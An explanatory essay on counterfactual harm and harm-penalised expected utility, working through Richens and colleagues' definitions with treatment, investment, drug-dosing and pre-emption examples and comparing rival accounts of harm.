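# Trading expected utility against expected harm when the model of the world may be wrong

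## What is expected harm, and how does it differ from a bad outcome?

An agent that follows a harm-averse decision rule counts harm separately from other losses when choosing under uncertainty. It scores each available action by its expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the harm it expects the action to cause. Here, an action harms someone to the extent that it leaves her worse off than a stated default action, such as giving no treatment, would have left her. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) formalized this idea in *Counterfactual harm* and built a decision rule on it.

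The utilities and probabilities in such a rule come from ordinary decision theory. The comparison with what would have happened otherwise comes from moral philosophy, and causal inference supplies the tools for computing it. Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so the agent has to estimate it using a model of the world, which may be wrong.

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when you are unsure what your choice will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Under the theory, carrying the umbrella is therefore the better choice.

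The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If getting wet has utility 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking free in the dry 8, the three outcomes rank as before, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Utility therefore needs a scale like temperature's, where the zero point and the unit are arbitrary but it makes sense to call one difference twice as large as another. Harm is a difference between two utilities, so it needs such a scale too.

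Richens and colleagues use the utility of the person the action affects, whom they call the user. The agent is whoever acts. In the usual case, the agent is a doctor choosing for a patient, who is the user. The size of the harm depends only on the user's utility, even if the agent has quite different aims or knows nothing about what the user wants.

### What would have happened otherwise

An agent can compute expected utility knowing only how likely each outcome is under each action. Computing expected harm takes more information, because harm compares two outcomes for the same person. Statisticians make such comparisons using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a given person would have under each action, whether or not anyone takes that action.

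Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as an example. Each person has two potential outcomes: her employment if she enrols and her employment if she does not. The programme makes the difference for her if she would have a job with it and none without it. But she either enrols or doesn't, so researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised experiment gives the programme's average effect by comparing average employment in the two groups, but it does not show how often the same person would have a job with the programme and none without it. That frequency depends on the joint distribution of potential outcomes, and so does expected harm.

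Whether an action harmed someone is what Wang and colleagues call a counterfactual question, as opposed to an interventional one. For example, somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. The interventional question is how choosing heads over tails affects your winnings on average, and the effect is zero because both calls do equally well. The counterfactual question is about this particular flip, on which you would have won $10,000 if you had called tails.

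Answering this question requires an account of how outcomes come about, such as a structural causal model. The model consists of a set of equations and the background random factors that feed into them. Once the background factors have their values, the equations determine everything else, including what would happen under actions that nobody takes. In the notation of *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025), a person's outcome under treatment w is a function f(w, X, U), where X is her recorded characteristics and U is the factors the analyst has not modelled. Changing w while holding X and U fixed gives her other potential outcome.

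A small model of this kind can describe a lamp. The model has one equation (the lamp lights if the switch is on and the bulb works) and one background factor (whether the bulb works, which it does 90% of the time). Suppose you turn the switch on and the room stays dark. The bulb must be dead. If you run the equation again with the same dead bulb and the switch off, the room is still dark, so turning the switch on made no difference this time, although on average it raises the chance of light from zero to 90%. We compute counterfactuals in larger models the same way. We use what happened as evidence about the background factors, then change the action and run the equations again with those factors held fixed.

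### The counterfactual comparative account of harm

The philosophical idea behind the formula is the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson (2018) argues against this account in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, but describes it as probably the most widely held. On this account, an action harms a person overall exactly when she would have been better off, all things considered, had nobody performed it, and benefits her overall exactly when she would have been worse off. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has harmed you in one respect but probably benefited you overall.

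The account is appealing partly because it is simple and partly because it explains how death can harm the person who dies, which many rival accounts cannot do. On this account, a fatal accident harms its victim because she would otherwise have had good years ahead.

Other philosophers define harm by the badness of the state that an action causes, such as pain, disease or death. Richens and colleagues object with the example of a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. The thief has harmed the winner, even though owning half a jackpot is not a bad state. An action can also be followed by a bad outcome without causing harm, as when a patient takes a drug and dies of a disease that would have killed her with or without it. Whether an outcome is bad depends only on the person's final state, but whether an action harmed her depends on how that state compares with the one she would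 have been in otherwise.

The best-known objection concerns cases where a second threat would have caused harm if the first had not. You punch me and break my nose. If you hadn't, somebody else would have hit me with a baseball bat and injured me more. The account implies that your punch benefited me, which many philosophers find plainly false. Richens and colleagues respond with a variant of their measure that counts only some of the causal routes from action to outcome, which makes it possible to hold the second attacker's behaviour fixed. The basic measure is enough for the simple medical cases below, which have no second attacker.

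A newer and more fundamental objection appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of a paper in *Synthese*. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that counterfactual accounts fail in most standard cases of harm, because it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. Similarly, there may be no fact about how a coin that nobody tossed would have landed. A structural causal model always gives an answer, because its background factors determine what would have happened to each person. If Wingårdh is right, the modeller has often added that fact herself. She can still calculate an expected harm, but the number then describes her model at least as much as her patients.

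The account's phrase "had nobody performed it" also doesn't specify what would have happened instead. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm against a default action. For a new drug, the natural default is a placebo or no treatment. The calculation requires a default, but people disagree about how to choose it, and the choice can change whether an action counts as harmful.

### Harm and benefit as quantities

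Write a for the action taken, d for the default action, x for the context (a patient's medical history, say), y for the actual outcome and U for the user's utility. Y(d) is the outcome that the same person would have had under the default. Richens and colleagues define the counterfactual harm of the action as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(d) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced. In words: for each such outcome, take the amount by which the default would have left the person better off, and count zero if it would not have. Then average these amounts, weighting each by the probability that the default would have led to that outcome for this person, given how things actually turned out. With outcomes on a continuous scale the sum becomes an integral.

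Counterfactual benefit is the same expression with the two utilities exchanged:

b(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(d) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(d, x, y′)}

The max{0, …} prevents one patient's gain from cancelling another patient's loss in the average. Without it, only the average effect would remain.

Both quantities apply once the outcome is known. Before acting, the agent averages them over the outcomes that the action might produce, which gives the expected harm E[h | a, x] and the expected benefit E[b | a, x]. The default action always has zero harm and zero benefit on this measure, because it is compared with itself. It can still be harmful compared with something else. For example, if a doctor's usual practice kills patients and is taken as the default, it has zero harm on this measure, even though it does a lot of harm compared with no treatment.

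Some researchers count harms without measuring their size. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe and criticise one such definition in *Counterfactual Harm*. Under this definition, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would fare worse with it than without it. The harm to a population is the proportion of people harmed, regardless of how badly each fares. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a harm rate for how many people are harmed and a harm value for how much. If one drug gives a tenth of its patients a headache they would not otherwise have had, and another kills a tenth who would have lived, the two have the same harm rate but very different harm values. The definition by Richens and colleagues measures how much harm is done. The harm rate and harm value are equal when the only outcomes are survival, with utility 1, and death, with utility 0.

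### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of that 40% survive anyway, so overall survival is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so overall survival is also 80%.

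To find the harm, one needs a model of who survives what. Theirs has three background factors, independent of one another:

- Robustness, with probability 0.5. A robust patient recovers from the disease without any treatment.
- Resistance, with probability 0.4. Treatment 1 has no effect on a resistant patient.
- Allergy, with probability 0.2. Treatment 2 kills an allergic patient.

In the model, a patient without treatment, which is the default action, survives if she is robust. With treatment 1, she survives if she is robust or not resistant. With treatment 2, she survives if she is not allergic.

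Treatment 1 harms a patient if she would have survived untreated but dies under treatment. Only robust patients survive untreated, and they all survive treatment 1 too, so the expected harm is 0. The treatment benefits a patient if she would have died untreated but survives with it. She must then be neither robust nor resistant, so the expected benefit is the probability of that, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

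Treatment 2 harms patients who are both robust and allergic, because they would have recovered on their own and the treatment kills them. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The treatment benefits patients who are neither robust nor allergic, so the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

In a group of 100 patients the expected numbers are these:

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
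|---|---|---|
| Survives, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survives, and would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

Each treatment leaves 20 patients dead. With treatment 1 all 20 would have died anyway. With treatment 2 only 10 of them would have.

The same model gives the harm in a single case once the outcome is known. A patient who dies under treatment 2 must have been allergic. Allergy and robustness are independent, so the chance that she would have lived untreated is still 0.5, and that is the harm h. A patient who dies under treatment 1 cannot have been robust and would have died untreated, so the harm is 0. Both deaths have utility 0, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish them. A fifth of patients die under treatment 2, so its average harm over all patients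 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the earlier figure.

Sawant and Stensrud favour a different definition, interventionist harm, on which a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility compared with the existing standard of care. If the standard here is no treatment, neither drug is harmful, since each raises survival by 30 percentage points. Someone who cares whether the doctor killed the patients, and not only how many die, will think this definition leaves something out. A practical argument for it is that a trial would record 80% survival for both drugs, so the difference in harm depends entirely on the three background factors.

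### The gain in utility equals benefit minus harm

In the example, treatment 1 has benefit 0.3 and harm 0, and treatment 2 has benefit 0.4 and harm 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 both times, and 0.3 is also what each treatment adds to the untreated survival rate of 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that this always happens:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | d, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

To prove this, let u be one person's utility under the action and v her utility under the default. If u is at least as large as v, her benefit is u − v and her harm is 0. If u is smaller, her benefit is 0 and her harm is v − u. In both cases, benefit minus harm equals u − v.

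Among everyone in context x who receives the action, benefit minus harm averages to E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]. This equals the average of u minus the average of v. The average of u is E[U | a, x]. The average of v is how well these same people would have fared, on average, under the default. It equals E[U | d, x] as long as no hidden factor affects both which action people receive and how well they do, which Richens and colleagues assume. Under that assumption, E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | d, x].

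The joint distribution drops out in the last step. The average of u depends only on how people fare under the action, and the average of v only on how they would fare under the default. Neither average depends on how the results under the action are paired with the results under the default, person by person. That pairing can change the harm and the benefit a great deal, but it always raises or lowers both by the same amount.

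The coin flip fits the identity too. Suppose utility is money and calling tails is the default. Calling heads is equally likely to leave you $10,000 worse off or $10,000 better off than calling tails would have. Its expected harm and expected benefit are therefore $5,000 each, and the difference between them is the average effect, which is zero.

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to how a given gain divides into benefit and harm. Adding the same amount K to an action's expected benefit and its expected harm leaves the difference between them, and so the expected utility, unchanged. Treatment 2 is treatment 1 with K = 0.1 added to both. In every 100 patients, it saves ten more who would have died untreated and kills ten who would have lived. Both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8, so the agent has no reason to prefer either one.

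Richens and colleagues call such an agent indifferent to harm, but it is indifferent only to harm that an equal benefit makes up for. A harm that brings no benefit lowers expected utility by its full amount, so the agent will avoid it.

### Harm-penalised utility

To break the tie, Richens and colleagues give harm an extra weight. They replace the utility U with the harm-penalised utility

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

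and have the agent maximise the expected value of V. The number λ (lambda) is the agent's harm aversion, a name they model on risk aversion. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and the agent maximises expected utility as before. A positive λ makes the agent harm-averse, meaning that it will give up some expected utility for a large enough reduction in expected harm. The formula also allows a negative λ, which describes an agent that would pay to cause harm.

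The identity gives λ a more direct reading. Substituting it into the expected value of V yields

E[V | a, x] = E[U | d, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) E[h | a, x]

The first term is the same for every action, so only the other two affect the choice. Ordinary utility already counts harm once, and the penalty counts it another λ times. The agent therefore requires 1 + λ units of expected benefit to offset each unit of expected harm, or two units when λ = 1.

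The expected harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ.

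## How does an agent behave when weighted harm is subtracted from its utility?

Suppose now that treatment 2 is the only drug available. It saves 40 of every 100 patients and kills 10 who would have recovered. Whether a harm-averse agent gives it depends on how large λ is.

### The price of a unit of harm

Richens and colleagues show that when the agent compares any two actions, each additional unit of expected harm must be offset by 1 + λ additional units of expected benefit. The expected utility of the default adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

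The default has no harm and no benefit, so an agent leaves it for an action a only if E[b | a] exceeds (1 + λ) E[h | a]. Subtract one E[h | a] from each side. What remains on the left is benefit minus harm, which is the gain in expected utility, and the condition becomes

E[U | a] − E[U | d] > λ E[h | a]

The agent acts only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm. Treatment 2 raises survival by 0.3 and has an expected harm of 0.1, so the agent gives it if λ is below 3. At λ = 3, the break-even ratio is four patients saved for each one killed, which is the treatment's ratio. An agent with a higher λ withholds it, and 50 patients in 100 die instead of 20.

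Harm and utility are in the same units, so λ is a pure number. An agent with λ = 3 makes the same choices whether we measure utility in lives, dollars or cents.

### From harm-seeking to extreme caution

When λ is below zero, the agent prefers treatment 2 to treatment 1, and at λ = −0.5 it would accept up to five extra deaths per 100 patients to use treatment 2 instead. At λ = −1 the harm term disappears from the score, so the agent maximises benefit regardless of harm, and below −1 harming people raises an action's score.

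As the weight λ rises from zero, neither the expected harm nor the expected utility of the chosen action can increase. Suppose a is the best action at one value, λ₁, and a′ is the best at a higher value, λ₂. Let u be the expected utility given up by moving from a to a′, and k the expected harm removed. Since a is best at λ₁, u must be at least λ₁k. Since a′ is best at λ₂, u can be at most λ₂k. Both can hold only if k is zero or positive, and then u is too.

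*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the same trade-off when an agent makes a series of decisions. The penalty is a weight β times the harm rate, which is the share of people harmed. Unlike λ, β is in units of outcome, so an agent with β = 5 gives up as much as five points of outcome to avoid a harm that is sure to happen, however slight. In one example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication for half the patients at each stage. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from one half to one quarter. The switch lowers the outcome by a quarter of a point per patient and the second-stage harm rate from one half to zero, so an agent makes it once β exceeds 0.5.

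A larger test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with records covering 60 months and four possible drug combinations, one of them the reference for measuring harm. These are the estimates under the assumption that a patient's outcomes under two treatments are uncorrelated:

| Penalty β | Expected outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
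| 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

Avoiding about three quarters of the harm reduced the outcome by 16%. The first step caused the largest reduction, lowering the outcome by 12% while avoiding a little over half of the harm.

When λ is very large, the agent picks whichever option has the highest expected utility among the default and the actions with zero expected harm. It rejects any other action once λ exceeds that action's gain in utility over the default divided by its expected harm. Treatment 1 remains an option because it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. Few real drugs would, since almost any drug makes somebody worse. An agent that took "first, do no harm" this literally would therefore mostly choose the default, even when that meant letting patients die.

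### Alice's investment

Richens and colleagues compare harm aversion with ordinary caution about risk in an example about money. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three things it could do:

- Multiply the investment by a number K between 0 and 20, which multiplies the return, gain or loss, by K.
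- Make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return for certain.
- Cancel the investment and give Alice back $80.

It can do only one of them. The default is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as K = 1. Alice's utility is the money she ends up with.

Richens and colleagues pair Alice's return under each action with her return under the default by modelling each return as the action's mean return plus its standard deviation times ε, a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution. The same ε applies whichever action the assistant takes, so a bad day on the market is bad at both K = 1 and K = 20. The harm figures depend on this assumption.

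Let ΔU be the action's mean minus the default's mean, and Δσ the action's standard deviation minus the default's. Alice then ends up better off than under the default by ΔU + Δσ ε, and the action harms her when this is negative. Averaging the shortfall over all values of ε gives

E[h | a] = |Δσ| φ(z) − ΔU Φ(−z), where z = ΔU / |Δσ|

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. Richens and colleagues write the same formula using the error function. If Δσ is zero, the action changes Alice's return by a fixed amount, and the harm equals the loss, or zero if there is no loss.

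For K above 1, ΔU and Δσ are both 100(K − 1), so z = 1 and the expected harm is 100(K − 1) × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about $8.33 for each unit of K above 1. For K below 1, the mean falls, z = −1, and the expected harm is about $108.33 for each unit below 1. Most of that harm is return that Alice gives up. For cancelling, ΔU = −20 and Δσ = −100, so z = −0.2 and the expected harm is about $50.69. Expected benefit is expected harm plus ΔU.

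| Action | Mean return | Standard deviation | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone (K = 1) | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158.30 | $2,058.30 |
| Halve it (K = 0.5) | $50 | $50 | $54.17 | $4.17 |
| Make the $10 trade | $110 | $100 | $0 | $10 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $50.69 | $30.69 |

Two of these harms differ from those in the appendix by Richens and colleagues, where sign errors give $59.94 per unit for K below 1 and the equivalent of $30.69 for cancelling. The second figure is the expected benefit of cancelling. The errors don't change any agent's choice.

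### Three agents, three choices

An agent that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. Alice's expected return is $2,000, but she has a 16% chance of losing money and a 2.3% chance of losing more than $2,000. If her own investment would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead.

The usual remedy in portfolio theory is to penalise variance, the square of the standard deviation. The agent then maximises the mean minus r times the variance, where r is its risk aversion. Multiplying by K scores 100K − 10,000rK², which is highest at K = 1/(200r), or at the limit of 20 if r is very small. As r rises, the agent lowers K smoothly from 20, reaching 1.6 at r = 0.003125. The score there is 80, the same as for cancelling, so at any higher r the agent cancels.

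The agent never makes the $10 trade. The trade scores 110 − 10,000r, since it leaves the variance of Alice's return unchanged. When r is below 0.003, some multiple of the investment scores higher, and when r is above 0.003, cancelling does. Richens and colleagues find this behaviour surprising, because the trade can only make Alice richer. They attribute it to the agent's objective, which does not separate losses the agent causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. The agent will cancel an investment to protect Alice from the market, even though cancelling costs her $20 on average.

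The variance-averse agent never makes the trade at these amounts, but if the trade were worth more than $11.25, the agent would make it for values of r close to 0.003125. The trade is free money, and the agent would always choose it if the only alternative were the default. It rejects the trade because other options do more for its objective. If Alice herself hates uncertainty, she may want to give up $20 on average to be sure of $80.

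A harm-averse agent never cancels and never picks a K below 1. Both lower Alice's expected return and sometimes leave her worse off than the default would have, so they score below the default at any λ of zero or more. That leaves multiplying by 20, which scores 2,000 − 158.30λ, and the trade, which scores 110 at every λ because it does no harm. The two scores are equal at λ = 1,890/158.30, or about 11.94, so the agent multiplies the investment by 20 below that value and makes the trade above it.

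An agent with λ = 10 requires eleven dollars of expected benefit for each dollar of expected harm. Multiplying the stake gives Alice about thirteen, so the agent still takes the same enormous gamble as one that maximises return. Moderate harm aversion would therefore be little help to someone who wanted an assistant to keep her money safe. The penalty restrains the agent from making her worse off than the default when the expected benefit is too small relative to the harm. It does nothing about risk she already bears, and it permits a great deal of new risk if the odds are good.

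### Why the agent jumps

The variance-averse agent lowers K gradually, while the harm-averse agent goes straight from K = 20 to the trade. The difference comes from the shapes of the two penalties. Variance grows with the square of K, so each extra unit of K costs more than the last, and the agent stops where the extra cost catches up with the extra return. Expected harm grows in a straight line. For K of 1 or more, the harm-averse agent's score is

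100 + (K − 1)(100 − 8.33λ)

Each extra unit of K changes the score by the same amount, so the agent prefers K = 20 if that amount is positive and K = 1 if it is negative. The sign changes at λ = 12.00, but the agent switches from K = 20 to the trade at a slightly lower value, λ = 11.94. At that point each extra unit of K still adds about 53 cents, so the 19 units between K = 1 and K = 20 add about $10, the same as the trade.

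No value of λ makes the agent settle on, say, K = 7. Someone who wanted that could instead set a cap on expected harm. An agent that maximises expected return while keeping expected harm to $50 or less would choose K = 7, for an expected return of $700. (If it could randomise, it would do slightly better by multiplying by 20 with a probability of 32% and making the trade otherwise, which brings in $707 on average.)

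*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats the penalty and the cap as two forms of one problem, but only one direction of this equivalence always holds. A policy that is best under a penalty is also best under a cap set at the harm it causes, because any policy with a higher outcome and no more harm would also have scored higher under the penalty. But when the agent has to pick a single action, as in the investment example, a choice can be best under a cap without being best under any penalty.

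### A dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also apply harm aversion to a medical problem, choosing a daily dose of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They take their model from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who combined five randomised trials in patients with schizoaffective symptoms. The trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which has 30 items scored from 1 to 7. The improvement y at a dose of a milligrams a day is

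y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

The first term is a straight line, and the second adds a smooth curve f(a) made of cubic pieces that join at 10 mg. The average values of θ₁ and θ₂ are 0.937 and −1.156, so each extra milligram helps less than the one before, until the effect peaks and then declines. In Crippa and Orsini's analysis, the peak is at 19.32 mg, where patients improve by 10.4 points more than on placebo.

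Richens and colleagues set utility equal to y and take a dose of zero as the default. They let θ₁ and θ₂ vary around their averages with variances of 0.03 and 0.10. The remaining noise, ε, is the same for a patient at every dose, so it cancels when they compare her outcome with the one she would have had without the drug. The normal-noise formula then applies, where ΔU is the average effect of the dose and Δσ is √(0.03a² + 0.10f(a)²), which grows as the dose rises.

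With λ = 0 the best dose is 19.3 mg, and with λ = 100 it is 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues justify such a large λ by the high ratio of benefit to harm that people expect of medicines. They also report that a dose below the peak can cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's effect, and that halving the harm costs only 0.2%. The 90% reduction needs a lower dose than 17.3 mg, as the formula shows:

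| Dose (mg a day) | Average effect (points) | Expected harm (points) | Change from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 | 10.40 | 0.0053 | – |
| 17.3 | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 0.9% less effect, 78% less harm |
| 16.3 | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 2.0% less effect, 90% less harm |

An agent would need a λ of roughly 320 to choose 16.3 mg.

### Flat at the top

The exchange is so favourable because the effect curve is flat at its peak while expected harm is still rising there. If the agent lowers the dose from the peak by a small amount δ, it avoids harm proportional to δ but loses effect proportional only to δ², because a smooth curve has no slope at its maximum. When δ is small, δ² is much smaller, so the first reduction in dose loses very little of the effect and removes a noticeable share of the harm. An agent with any positive λ therefore chooses a dose below the peak.

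The argument holds for any quantity that an agent can adjust smoothly, if expected utility has a rounded maximum and harm is still rising there. (If harm were falling, the agent would go past the maximum instead.) It doesn't apply to Alice's investment, where the expected return rises at a constant rate up to the limit of K = 20, so a small λ changes nothing. The agents treating HIV patients chose among four drug combinations and couldn't make small adjustments, which may be why they gave up more utility for each reduction in harm.

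At λ = 1, the agent lowers the dose of aripiprazole by less than a tenth of a milligram. In this model, the harm at the peak is only about a two-thousandth of the effect, even though Richens and colleagues conclude that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme harm. Cutting such a small harm by 90% matters only to an agent with a very large λ.

The harm figures also have a weak basis. In Crippa and Orsini's analysis, 0.03 and 0.10 are the variances of the pooled estimates of θ₁ and θ₂, so they measure uncertainty about the average curve, not how much patients differ from one another. Patients' scores within the arms of the five trials had standard deviations of 18 to 29 points, but the model places that variation in ε, where it cancels. The expected harm of 0.0053 points is therefore closer to a measure of doubt about whether the drug works on average than to a count of patients it makes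 worse.

Richens and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that θ₁ and θ₂ vary independently. Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05 between them, so errors in one tend to offset errors in the other. Including the covariance lowers the standard deviation at the peak from about 4.0 points to 1.7, and the expected harm to less than a billionth of a point. An agent with λ = 100 would then effectively stay at the peak. The study demonstrates how the rule works, but a doctor could not use it to determine how much harm a lower dose would prevent.

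Newer evidence suggests that the top of the curve is flatter and begins at a lower dose. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies of aripiprazole in 3,228 adults and found that the effect levels off between 8 and 12 mg a day, with 10.2 mg achieving 95% of the maximum. On Crippa and Orsini's curve, a similar dose achieves only 80%. The exact point is uncertain, because other reasonable ways of fitting the curve put the plateau anywhere from 10 to 20 mg.

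The utility in the dose study leaves out side effects, which tend to increase with the dose. If 10 mg does nearly as much good as 19 mg, an agent that counted side effects as harm could have a good reason to choose a dose well below 17 mg, even with a λ much smaller than 100.

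## Harm compared with what?

The harm figures for the two treatments all took no treatment as the default action. A different default can reverse the agent's choice. The model that Richens and colleagues built for the example determines what would happen to each patient under all three options, so we can measure the harm of each option against any of the others:

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
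|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Each figure is the share of patients who die under the option but would have lived under the default. In the bottom row, for example, 20% of patients die on treatment 1. Four-fifths of them have no allergy and would have lived on treatment 2, so the harm is 0.16.

The drugs have the same survival rate, so an agent with any positive λ picks the one that does less harm. The agent picks treatment 1 if the default is no treatment, but treatment 2 if the default is treatment 2, even though the patients and the drugs are the same. If a hospital already uses treatment 2 and the agent takes usual practice as its default, it will keep giving the drug that kills allergic patients.

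### Choosing a default action

The choice matters especially when somebody fails to act. Suppose Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that she could have given to Bob. He would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account seems to imply that she harmed him. Intuitively, she only failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

Richens and colleagues deal with it by making "don't give Bob the clubs" the default action, so Alice does zero harm by keeping them. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is to hand over the clubs. If having them is worth 1 to Bob, Alice now does a harm of 1 by keeping them. The two stories have the same equations and utilities, and differ only in whether Alice owes Bob the clubs. The modeller has to settle that question before calculating the harm, so the calculation can't help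 answer it.

The choice of default also affects the harm in medical cases. If a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies, Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default, so the harm is zero. If a doctor gives no treatment when clinical guidelines required treatment 1, and the patient dies, they take treatment 1 as the default. The patient who died had a 60% chance of responding to it, so the harm is 0.6.

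Some applications have a more obvious default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that gives a human expert a shortlist of possible answers. The default is the expert deciding alone, so the software does harm only when the expert would have been right without it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead defines harm for any pair of actions, by how many people would have done better with the action that is worse on average. An agent with several options still has to decide which pairs matter.

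We could also compare people with their own past. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a version of this view, in which an event harms someone if it causes her to be worse off relative to a historical baseline. Bob had no clubs yesterday and has none today, so Alice hasn't harmed him, and we can conclude this without asking what she owed him. The comparison is less useful for a patient whose disease is progressing. She may be worse off than last month even if she is taking a drug that helps, so we still need to know what the drug caused.

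### When a second threat is waiting

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob loses his clubs either way, so the plain definition gives a harm of zero. This is pre-emption, as in the earlier case of the punch and the baseball bat.

Richens and colleagues call their variant for such cases path-specific harm, because the modeller selects which causal paths count. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by stopping Eve from taking them. To measure the direct harm, we change Alice's action to the default of not stealing but keep Eve's actual behaviour. Eve did not steal the clubs, so Bob keeps them and the harm is 1. In larger models, we rerun the equations under the default action, letting the change spread along the selected paths and using actual values everywhere else.

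Cases of "preventing worse" are harder. Richens and colleagues discuss two:

- Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal it all. Alice steals $1 first, which makes it impossible for Eve to rob him.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him, so she shoots him, and he dies painlessly.

Both stories have the same equations. Bob's utility is 2 if nobody does anything to him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. The default is that Alice does nothing.

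| Case | Harm, plain definition | Harm, direct route only | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her own golf clubs | 0 | 0 | No harm |
| Alice steals Bob's clubs before Eve can | 0 | 1 | Harm |
| Alice steals $1 before Eve can steal $2 | 0 | 1 | Harm |
| Alice shoots Bob before Eve can torture him | 0 | 1 | No harm |

Neither measure matches every intuition. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct harm for the thefts and the plain definition for the shooting, because Alice fired to stop Eve. The $1 theft and the shooting have identical equations and utilities, so no formula could separate them using only those. The extra information here is Alice's reason for acting.

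The choice of routes also affects what an agent does. Suppose Alice maximises harm-penalised utility. On the plain definition, shooting scores 1 and holding fire scores 0. If she counts only the direct route, shooting scores 1 − λ, so when λ is above 1 she holds fire and lets Eve torture Bob to death. With path-specific harm, benefit minus harm also need not equal the gain in utility. The theft of the clubs has a direct harm of 1 and no direct benefit, yet it leaves Bob's utility unchanged. As a result, 1 + λ is no longer the number of units of benefit needed to offset one unit of harm.

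Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that the choice of routes gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who measure causal effects along particular routes also have to choose them. That answer seems right when the aim is to describe what happened, but it is less reassuring when the choice determines whether the agent shoots.

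### A default utility in place of a default action

Beckers and colleagues base their rival account on actual causation. On the simplest test of causation, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Actual causation lets us hold other facts fixed at their actual values while we apply this test. If we hold fixed that Eve did not steal the clubs, Bob would have kept them but for Alice, so Alice caused the loss. Path-specific harm also holds facts fixed, but it depends on which routes the modeller chooses, whereas here any set of facts that produces a difference is enough.

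The account also compares an action with every available alternative, and it replaces the default action with a default utility, d. This is a level of well-being, and an outcome counts as harm only if it falls below that level. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which has an expanded version from May 2026, define the amount of harm as the largest value of

max{0, min{d, u(o′)} − u(o)}

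where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome. The outcome o′ can be any outcome for which this is true: taking this action rather than some alternative caused o rather than o′. If there is no such outcome, the harm is zero.

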